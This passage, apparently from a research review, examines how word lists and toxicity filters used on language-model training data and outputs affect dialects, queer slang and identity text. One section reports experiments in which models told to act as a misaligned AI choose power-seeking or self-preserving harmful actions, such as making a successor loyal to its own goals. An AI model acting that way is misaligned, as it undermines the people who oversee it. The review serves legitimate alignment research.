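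Ngo and colleagues still applied a word list first. It came from Carnegie Mellon University, and they had deleted entries such as "asian" and "canadian" that would have removed ordinary mentions of people. Their trigger phrases about politics worked better than those about sexism or homophobia. They also warn that someone could write such phrases to remove opposing opinions from a corpus.

### Perspective's closure and the case for lists

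A word list takes little compute to run, and anyone can read it. If an entry such as "married to" causes false matches, a developer can see why and delete it. The same list will give the same result on the same text in ten years. A developer who finds a similar mistake in a classifier usually has to guess the cause, change the training examples and retrain it, without knowing what else will change.

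Jigsaw's Perspective classifier handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, and the published documentation did not mention this limit. A developer who submitted whole pages would have received scores based only on the opening of each page. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a fixed version. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or what texts they saw, outsiders could measure the bias against AAE but not trace its source.

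Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun a filter that relied on Perspective, whereas Shutterstock's word list from 2012, though neglected, will still work. Hartmann and colleagues have, however, published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts.

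The obvious replacements solve only some of these problems. Detoxify is open, so a developer can keep a fixed copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author meant. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Guardrails such as Llama Guard let developers write their own definition of harm in a prompt, which is easier to read than a set of labels, but developers rarely record which version of the prompt they used.

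Developers can also combine the two methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filter in GPT-4's technical report, but Soldaini and colleagues also read OpenAI's separate safety documentation and report that the company used both word-based rules and classifiers to remove erotic and other prohibited content from GPT-4's training data. OpenAI has published neither the words nor the classifiers, so its word list is no easier to inspect than its classifiers.

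## Do models trained on filtered text serve these groups worse?

Models trained on filtered text probably do serve these groups worse, but the evidence is better for toxicity classifiers than for word lists. When researchers trained models on text that a strict classifier had filtered, the models became worse at predicting African American English (AAE) and text about women and ethnic minorities. An audit also found that a shopping chatbot gave worse answers to questions in some dialects, but it did not test whether filtering was the cause. None of these studies measures the effect of the Shutterstock list alone on how well a model handles these groups' text.

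The removal rates for C4 show only that the filter removed a group's text. They don't show that a model trained on the remaining text handles such text worse, or that people are worse off as a result. A model might learn enough AAE from the pages a blocklist missed, and a model that predicts AAE tweets badly might still answer an AAE speaker's question correctly.

Researchers usually test how well a model handles a text by measuring its loss. At each token, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *n* tokens,

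loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log P(token | all earlier tokens).

A lower loss is better. Perplexity, another common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so if the loss rises by 0.1, perplexity rises by about 11%.

### Detoxifying a finished model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, less toxic. None of them filtered the pretraining corpus. One method changed the model itself, by training it further on online comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The other three changed only the output:

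- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal calculations while it generates text.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

The researchers measured perplexity for every method except output filtering, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Perplexity rose on toxic tweets, as intended, but also on harmless ones. Among harmless tweets, it rose more for those in AAE or with words such as "gay" and "Muslim" than for those in White-aligned English. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 for harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 for tweets with identity mentions.

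Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English with all the methods. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting plotted for GeDi, one of the methods, it was almost 400 times as high, though the model would not be much use to anyone at that setting.

Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with the original model's. The detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in AAE. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often on AAE prompts as on White-aligned ones.

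The White-aligned tweets in this experiment are a poor comparison, because crowdworkers produced them by rewriting AAE tweets in standard English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined that collection in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. The crowdworkers were told to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and delete emoticons. Many also deleted swear words, against instructions, and in over 10% of pairs the AAE tweet had more of them. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference between casual and formal writing. The tweets with identity mentions came directly from Twitter, so comparing them with the rewritten tweets has the same weakness.

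The detoxification methods were also trained on online comments, which differ from tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains some of the rise in perplexity. Training another copy of GPT-2 on a random sample of the comments, including toxic ones, would show how much.

### Filtering the training data

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues scored C4's documents for toxicity with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the rest. In the table, "toxic output" is the share of non-toxic prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic.

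| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The damage came from more than having less text. Filtering at a threshold of 0.1 removed 43% of the training documents, and the model still predicted the least toxic text almost as well as before, but its loss on the most toxic text rose by 0.66, which nearly doubles perplexity. Only the strictest threshold did much general damage, leaving the model about as good overall as one less than a third of its size.

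Welbl and colleagues compared the filtered models with the standard one on text about different groups. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about female actors. It also raised the loss more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for those about European Americans. The largest rise was for Hispanic Americans, although the standard model had predicted text about them best. Wikipedia sentences are rarely abusive, so this is good evidence that the filter made the model worse at predicting harmless text.

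Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned ones. These tweets came from Blodgett and colleagues' collection and kept their original wording, but the grouping still depends on an automatic dialect classifier.

The experiment does not measure the effect of a word list. The version of C4 that Welbl and colleagues used had already been filtered with the Shutterstock list, so even the standard model had learned from text without the blocked pages. Their thresholds were also much stricter than the 0.3 to 0.9 that Perspective's documentation recommends. Even the mildest threshold removed 15% of documents, twice the share that the list removes from C4.

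### What changing the output does

Welbl and colleagues also tested an output filter, in which the model generates up to four continuations and stops when a classifier accepts one. This cut the standard model's toxic output from 44% to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest training filter. A developer who only wants less toxic output may therefore not need to remove anything from the training data.

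But an output filter can suppress a subject without much effect on loss. Suppose it accepts every possible text with a probability of at least *ε*. It can then lower the probability of a text to no less than *ε* times its original value, so the loss per token rises by at most

−(ln *ε*)/*n*.

If a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts about actresses, and each text has 100 tokens, the loss on those texts rises by at most 0.046 and perplexity by less than 5%. Yet the system almost never produces such a text. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that a small difference in loss between groups does not show that a system treats them equally.

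Automatic toxicity scores can mislead in the other direction. When the researchers prompted the most strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective rated the output toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of White-aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found no clear difference. In a separate test, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored as probably toxic contained the word "gay".

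The raters also found little difference in general quality between filtered and unfiltered models, at most 4% in how grammatical the text was and 1% in how comprehensible it was. So a higher loss did not necessarily produce text that readers found worse, although this comparison did not separate AAE prompts from others.

### Less toxic models are worse at detecting toxicity

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list. They made five filtered copies, each without the documents whose Perspective toxicity scores exceeded a set threshold, from 0.95 down to 0.3, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each copy. Stricter filtering made the models' output less toxic, but it also made them worse at recognising toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples.

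Worse detection of toxic text could harm the people a filter is supposed to protect. The detection tests included stereotypes and subtle prejudice against minorities, which a moderation system has to recognise without relying on obvious slurs. The best detector was trained on text filtered in the opposite way, by removing the documents rated least toxic.

Filtering also affected question answering. Removing 2% of documents made little difference, but removing 24% lowered average performance by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of training text may be responsible. Their quality filter gives some reason to doubt this, since it removed over half of C4 and average performance was still 0.7% above the unfiltered model's. But a quality filter removes a lot of useless text, so a fair comparison would use a model trained on C4 with documents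 removed at random. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of about 1% could be due to chance.

Since these experiments were done, developers have moved to much larger models and put far more work into shaping their behaviour after pretraining, which might repair some of the damage. Longpre and colleagues found that further training on a task did not erase the effects of pretraining choices, but they tested this only on small models and narrow tasks.

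### Queer slang and quality filters

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang, taken from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles and covering more than 500 terms. The researchers used it to test models from DataDecide, a suite for comparing 25 training corpora. They measured fit in bits per byte, which is a text's total loss divided by its length in bytes and by ln 2. Unlike loss per token, this measure allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

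The billion-parameter models did worse on drag and non-binary slang than on other queer slang. With all 25 corpora, they also did worse on slang from African-American and Latine communities than on terms with no specified ethnic origin, so this gap is unlikely to come from a fault in just one corpus. Some of these terms may be rarer in writing, whatever filters a developer uses.

Veloso and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing how well one model trained on Dolma predicted each term with the scores that Dolma's own filters gave to sentences containing the term. The model's performance had no significant correlation with toxicity scores, but the model was worse at predicting terms whose sentences the quality filter rated low. This suggests that quality filters are a more likely cause of the poor predictions than toxicity filters.

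The result is only a correlation in one small model. Unusual sentences may get low quality scores and also be hard to predict, even if no filter removed anything like them. The toxicity scores were also less likely to show an effect because the researchers had kept only harmless sentences, and Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged just 7.81% of them. The Shutterstock list could have a different effect because it blocks some slurs that queer people have reclaimed, even in harmless sentences.

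Adding relevant text did help. Veloso and colleagues trained another model, OLMo-1B, on 80% of their sentences (about 2,700), and its score improved from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte. That is a large gain from so little text, though some of the gain may come from learning the style of short, casual remarks rather than the slang.

### A chatbot's answers to dialect questions

Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, to test whether some users get worse service. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five varieties of English: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean. They also made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.

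Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. It was also more likely to ask for clarification or say it lacked information when the question was in Indian or Singaporean English. Typing errors made the differences larger.

Many of Rufus's failures came on product questions that left out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?". It failed on 25 of 36 such prompts (69%), compared with 6 of 108 prompts that included the verb (6%). These 144 prompts seem to be only six questions in 24 versions each, so the percentages might change a lot with other questions, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

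Deas and colleagues found that the Shutterstock list also made this construction rarer in C4, but the audit gives another possible explanation for Rufus's failures. When Rufus failed, it searched for other products instead of answering. Without "is", the question looks like a string of search terms, so the fault may lie in how Rufus decides when to run a search. Amazon built Rufus on its own model, and the audit did not examine that model's training data.

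The audit shows a practical problem, since a shopper has to rephrase the question or go without an answer. It does not show how often real shoppers have this problem. The program's rules may not match how people write to a chatbot, and many of its Chicano English questions were identical to the standard ones. Yang's reasoning tests in *The Dialect Tax* suggest that the problem extends beyond shopping.

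### A matched test of the Shutterstock list

The main gap in the research is a comparison, on text by and about these groups, of models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered with the word list. Longpre and colleagues come closest, because they also applied the Shutterstock list to their version of C4. They tested question answering, toxic output and toxicity detection, but not how well the models handled AAE or other dialects.

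The two public versions of C4 make a fuller test possible. Simply training one model on each would be a fair start, but the versions differ in size and in which copies of repeated lines they keep. A cleaner design would start from the version without the list and make three corpora from it:

| Corpus | How to make it |
| --- | --- |
| Listed | Remove every page that contains a listed word |
| Random | Remove the same number of pages at random, matched for length |
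| Restored | Apply the list, then put back the pages that human reviewers or a tested classifier judge harmless |

Comparing the listed and random models would show what the list does beyond shrinking the corpus. Comparing the listed and restored models would show how much of the damage developers could avoid by keeping more of the harmless text. All the models should train on the same number of tokens. About 150 billion would work, because C4 has 156 billion after the list is applied, so no model would need to train on the same page twice.

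For each group, the main result would be

*D* = (*L*listed − *L*random on the group's text) − (*L*listed − *L*random on comparison text),

where *L* is the loss. A positive *D* means that the list damaged the model's handling of the group's text more than its handling of other text. Researchers should train each version several times from different random starting points, since *D* could be small enough to be an accident of one training run.

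The choice of test text matters as much as the training. AAE speakers should write the AAE samples, and speakers of mainstream English should write about the same subjects in an equally casual style. Researchers should report results separately for texts with and without blocklisted words, because a model trained without an obscenity will predict it badly. The test should also include articles about same-sex marriage, transgender people and women's health published after C4's April 2019 crawl, so that none could be in the training data.

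Measuring loss would show only whether the model predicts the text less well. To find out whether it serves people worse, researchers would have to give all the models the same further training as assistants and ask members of each group to use them without knowing which is which. They could then count the correct answers and the number of times people had to rephrase a question.

Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens would take about 1.35 × 10²¹ calculations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 940 hours. Training nine models, three for each corpus, would take roughly 8,400 processor-hours, which a well-funded university group could afford.

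The effect on AAE may be small, because C4 contains very little AAE with or without the list. If *D* is close to zero for AAE, dropping the list would help its speakers very little.

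## Can the choice of list change what a model values?

A blocklist can change what a model knows and how it behaves. When researchers used a list to remove text about AI from a training corpus, the model chose harmful actions less often in tests of how an AI should act. When another team removed text about dangerous biology, the model learned much less about the subject, and further training on biology papers did not easily restore that knowledge. Neither team used a profanity list, so it is still unknown whether the Shutterstock list changes what a model treats as good or offensive.

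### Knowledge, behaviour and values

A model's knowledge is the information it can draw on, such as which drug treats an infection. Competence with dialect or slang is closest to knowledge. A model's behaviour is what it tends to do in a given role, such as refusing a request or lying to a user. "Values" here means the model's judgements about what is good, bad or offensive, such as whether it labels a post hateful, and doesn't imply that the model cares about anything.

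A model's behaviour can change while its knowledge stays the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 thousands of dilemmas, each with a safe action and a harmful one. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time. When told to answer as a misaligned AI (one that puts its own power and survival above human instructions), it chose the harmful action 99% of the time. It could tell the two actions apart in both cases.

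### A hand-written list about AI

Tice and colleagues studied whether models learn to misbehave from training on text about AI that misbehaves. The web has many stories about murderous computers and many research papers about the risk that AI may deceive people. A model that is told it is an AI might imitate the AI described in these texts.

To test this, they wrote a blocklist by hand. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed an AI or another non-human intelligence in conflict with people, and aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The finished list flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter final stage with more high-quality text. Because they designed the list around the labelled documents, it probably misses more of these conflicts in other text.

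The list has 685 terms. Any one of 221 of them is enough to remove a document. These include the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the names of AI companies, and technical terms such as "transformer". The other 464 remove a document only if it contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a second word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The two words can be anywhere in the document, so the rule would remove a long travel article that mentions a robot waiter at the start and a dangerous road at the end.

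Filtering also removed much ordinary text. The flagged documents were mostly about science, software, biology and ecology, or military and government matters. The terms that matched most often included "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers", a word that also refers to a common electrical device. The removed documents included a news report about a public meeting on military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking.

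Tice and colleagues accepted these losses because they wanted to catch nearly everything relevant, and they say such a crude list is probably unsuitable for a commercial model. The list removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so the results don't isolate the effect of stories about AI misbehaving.

### How the AI list changed the model's choices

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered model, they repeated some of the remaining documents to make up for the removed ones. For other models, they added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

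They then had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and a textbook about AI safety. In one question, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Random guessing would select the harmful action half the time. The added documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The prompt identified each model as an AI.

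| Training text | Articles, before | Articles, after | Textbook, before | Textbook, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4.2% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

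Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of harmful choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding good examples lowered it by about 35 points on both. Once the good examples were in the corpus, filtering made little difference. A developer who wants a better-behaved model would therefore probably gain more from adding good examples than from removing text. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly, from an average score of 0.49 on seven standard tests to 0.48.

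Before post-training, the filtered model gave more answers on a personality questionnaire that suggested narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate people. Tice and colleagues think it had learned so little about how an AI should behave that its answers moved closer to chance. This lack of knowledge can't explain the main result, because filtering moved that score away from 50%.

The order of the options might explain part of the gap. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% once researchers average over both orders, and the unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position. This preference was small on most prompts, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The team also trained each model only once.

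### A list drawn from biology papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the blocklist for *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to release a model that knew little about biological weapons and would be hard to retrain to help build them. They started with 15,231 research papers as a safer stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms from these papers that would rarely appear in general text, then checked each term separately for relevance to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers came from those 15,231 papers.

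The resulting list had 6,178 terms, nine times as many as the AI list. The software flagged a document only if it contained at least two of them. In tests on labelled documents, the list had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on a research collection and 44% once the researchers added ordinary web documents, so about half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Precision on the whole web is probably much lower, because it depends on how rare the target is:

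precision = recall × (share of documents that are targets) / (share of documents flagged).

The list flagged 8.42% of the web corpus. If 1% of the documents contained the target knowledge, precision would be about 12% (0.98 × 1 / 8.42). The 1% is an assumption, but it is close to the 0.94% that the researchers removed when a second filter checked the flagged documents at a strict setting.

The second filter was a small classifier that checked each flagged document and released those it classified as harmless. At the looser setting used in the main experiments, it released nearly half of the flagged documents in the final training stage. The pipeline still removed an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices, and a programmers' discussion of how to stop others from copying code.

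O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They also used a harder version that hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Filtering | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
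| List, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. The average score on four tests of general ability fell by half a point with the list alone. It rose slightly when the classifier checked the list's matches, but the rise may be chance because it came mainly from one test, which involved predicting the last word of a passage.

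The loss of knowledge lasted. When the researchers retrained the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, the filtered models resisted relearning the material more than ten times as long as models that had only received safeguards after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those later safeguards but did not restore the knowledge that the list had kept out. The filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt.

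These models could also serve as a control for the AI experiment. Both teams trained models of the same size on the same web corpus, and their lists flagged similar shares of it. Someone could give the biology-filtered model the same midtraining as the AI-filtered one, then ask it the same questions about AI. If its rate of harmful choices also fell to about 31%, the missing text about AI could not be the reason. Both teams have released their models, so this test would take far less compute than pretraining a new model.

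### Why toxic text may be different

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A scientific fact appears in a small number of documents, and a good list can catch most of them. People can be hateful in ordinary words on almost any subject, so a model can learn toxicity from countless documents.

They tested this idea on two small models from Maini and colleagues, who had filtered toxic and harmful text out of one model's training data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into helping with harmful requests than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to trick with a series of bad examples in the prompt.

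The AI list is a partial exception because it did change a tendency. But the tendency concerned only one role, and most text about AI contains words that a list can match.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They mixed posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, into C4, whose pages had already been filtered with the Shutterstock list. They kept the amount of C4 constant while raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, and trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture. They then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic.

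The table shows toxicity scores from one set of prompts, on a scale where 100 is the worst. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity, as it writes, away from a pattern associated with toxicity.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 plus 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
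| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment then worked better on that model. Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. For two directions *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ of length 1, the overlap is |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, which runs from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. In a very small test model, concepts with few training examples overlapped more with other concepts. If toxicity overlaps with informal speech, for example, a developer who pushes a model away from one also pushes it away from the other. More examples of toxicity would help separate the two.

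This is the closest of these experiments to profanity filtering, but it doesn't reverse the effect of the Shutterstock list. Restoring the blocked pages would bring back medical articles and court reports as well as abuse, and 10% is a very large share of 4chan text. Above that share, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The scores also came from Perspective, which is itself biased against some harmless text.

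A little evidence suggests that the list reduces toxicity in an untreated model. Welbl and colleagues found that their model trained on C4 was slightly less toxic than GPT-2. They attribute this to the training text, since 0.6% of C4's documents scored as toxic, compared with 4.3% for GPT-2's corpus. But the two corpora differ in many ways besides the word list.

The AI experiment had a similar reversal. The model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining made harmful choices most often before post-training, but less often than the filtered model afterwards. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the model made harmful choices about 47% of the time after post-training, more often than with no added text. So bad behaviour may be easier to correct if the model sees it early, but seeing it only late can do harm that lasts through post-training.

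### Political leaning and judgements of hate

The most direct evidence on values comes from adding text with a political slant. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right. They measured each model's leaning with the political compass test, which uses reactions to 62 statements to give a social score and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

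Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (fairly conservative) to −3.03 (fairly liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

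Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the models differed in which groups they protected best:

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
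| LGBTQ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were one or two points better at recognising hatred of Black and LGBTQ people. According to the paper's summary, right-leaning models were better at recognising hatred of white people and men, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts did worst for men.

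The researchers had used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text from all the political corpora. The shifts therefore came from text that had passed a hate-speech filter, so a corpus without slurs can still change what a model treats as hateful. But these corpora differed in opinion throughout, whereas a profanity list removes pages regardless of their opinions. Any political shift from such a list would probably be smaller than one from deliberate political filtering. The compass test is also a rough measure, because its scoring is unclear and it focuses on Western debates.

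### Removing words instead of documents

A developer can also keep a document but stop the model from learning the unwanted parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They marked the medical tokens with a classifier rather than a word list. They then either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

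Filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents. For the same loss of medical ability, it did less damage to the model's handling of biology. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the medical tokens hurt the prediction of medical text as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, so developers can't assume that a larger model will make up for filtered text.

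The models without medical training also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model. This differs from the findings on toxicity and fits the idea that filtering affects knowledge and general tendencies differently.

A similar method could solve the worst problem with C4's rule, since a clinical study would lose only the word "sex". Replacing listed words without a classifier would still remove harmless uses of them, and the model would learn little about words it needs to recognise in abusive posts. A model that sees the words in training but isn't trained to produce them might keep some ability to recognise them, though Rathi and Radford did not test profanity.

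### Whether later training undoes the effect

Post-training reduced the effect of the AI list by an amount that depended on the prompt. When the prompt said "You are an AI assistant", about 70% of the original gap between the filtered and unfiltered models remained. Without that statement, about 30% remained on the article questions and 26% on the textbook questions.

Telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of harmful choices on the textbook questions from 29.2% to 38.8%. The same prompt raised the filtered model's rate only from 24.6% to 25.7%. This suggests that post-training had partly hidden what the unfiltered model learned about AI, and that mentioning the role made it affect the model's choices again.

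More thorough post-training might do better. Tice and colleagues' safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic requests, but their questions were about deception and power-seeking. Two other open models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the harmful action only about 13% of the time without this list, so ordinary differences in training can matter more than the filter.

Studies of models' internal workings also suggest that post-training hides some tendencies without removing them. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Afterwards, the model still distinguished between partisan positions internally, but the distinction no longer affected what it wrote. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven families of models acquired their internal organisation of moral concepts during pretraining, and that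 post-training rearranged it.

Pretraining can even influence the tools that developers use to correct a model. One such tool is the reward model, which scores a model's answers during post-training so that the model learns to prefer the better ones. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

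Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models. Llama and Gemma differ in far more than how their developers filtered text, so the difference can't be attributed to a blocklist. But if a list did change a pretrained model's values, a reward model built on that model could carry the change into post-training.

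### What carries over to profanity lists

The Shutterstock list removed 7% to 8% of C4's pages, close to the shares that the AI and biology lists flagged, so the amount of text removed is no reason to dismiss these results. The lists differ more in coverage. The AI and biology lists each caught nearly everything on one subject, while a profanity list removes part of the text on many subjects. For example, more than half of the pages labelled as African American English remained after the Shutterstock list was applied.

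Models can learn a lot from the text a filter leaves in. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English pages, even though its developers had tried to train it on English alone. C4 still contains disguised obscenities, discussions of sex in polite language, and plenty of text about gay people, so a model trained on it is unlikely to show the near-total ignorance seen in the biology experiment.

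The choice of list seems more likely to change a model's associations than its values, but the direction of that change is hard to predict. Removing offensive or sexual pages that mention "lesbian" might make a model connect the word less with pornography, but removing pages about same-sex marriage could have the opposite effect. Counting removed pages can't show which effect is stronger.

Researchers could test this by training matched models with and without the Shutterstock list, then asking each to judge pairs of sentences that differ only in who they describe, such as a man kissing his husband and a man kissing his wife. If the list changed a model's values, the gap between the two judgements would differ between the models. Researchers could then give the models identical post-training and repeat the test, with and without a prompt that makes the model a content moderator, to see whether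 the difference had gone or was only hidden.

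## What do word lists block when a model answers?

Word lists applied while a model is in use have blocked country names, political terms and people's names as well as slurs. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, put "Israel", "Palestine" and "communist" on the list for its coding assistant, Copilot. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-reply with an error when it reached any of six people's names. These lists don't change what the model has learned, and a company can correct them within days. But users often see only a missing suggestion or an unexplained error, so they may not realise a list exists.

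### Before, during and after writing

A company can search the user's prompt for listed words before the model receives it. If the software finds one, it refuses the prompt and the model never runs. Microsoft describes a check of this kind for Copilot, in which prompts first go to a GitHub server that screens them for toxic or inappropriate language, relevance, and attempts to get round the rules.

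A coding assistant sends the model much more than the user has just typed. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions, the feature uses the code around the cursor and snippets from other open files to suggest code as a programmer types. If the blocklist check covers all of this text, a listed word in one file could stop suggestions in another.

A company can also make chosen words less likely while the model is writing. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability *p*. The software can lower the odds of a listed token, *p*/(1 − *p*), before it picks one:

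new odds = *e*^*b* × old odds,

where *b* is a negative number. With *b* = −5, a token that had a 20% chance falls to about 0.2%. But a token that had a 99% chance still has a 40% chance, so a word that the context strongly calls for, as in a well-known quotation, may appear anyway. A much larger penalty would rule it out almost completely.

This method penalizes tokens, and many words consist of several tokens. A penalty on the first token of a listed word also suppresses harmless words that begin with the same token. The user sees no error because the model writes something else, so this kind of list is the hardest to notice from outside.

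The last option is to search the answer for listed words. When the software finds a match, it can withhold the answer, cut it off or replace it with an error message. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a match near the end may come after the user has read most of the text. Holding the text back until the check finishes would avoid this, but users would wait longer.

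Developers can undo a mistake in an output list by deleting the entry. If they filtered the training data instead, they have to train a model again, and even further training did not easily restore what O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter had removed.

A bad entry, though, keeps causing the same mistake until someone deletes it. If a list wrongly blocks one answer in 100,000, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them daily. Someone who maintains a hospital database, where "sex" is a column in many tables, could run into the same false match all day, while most users would never encounter it.

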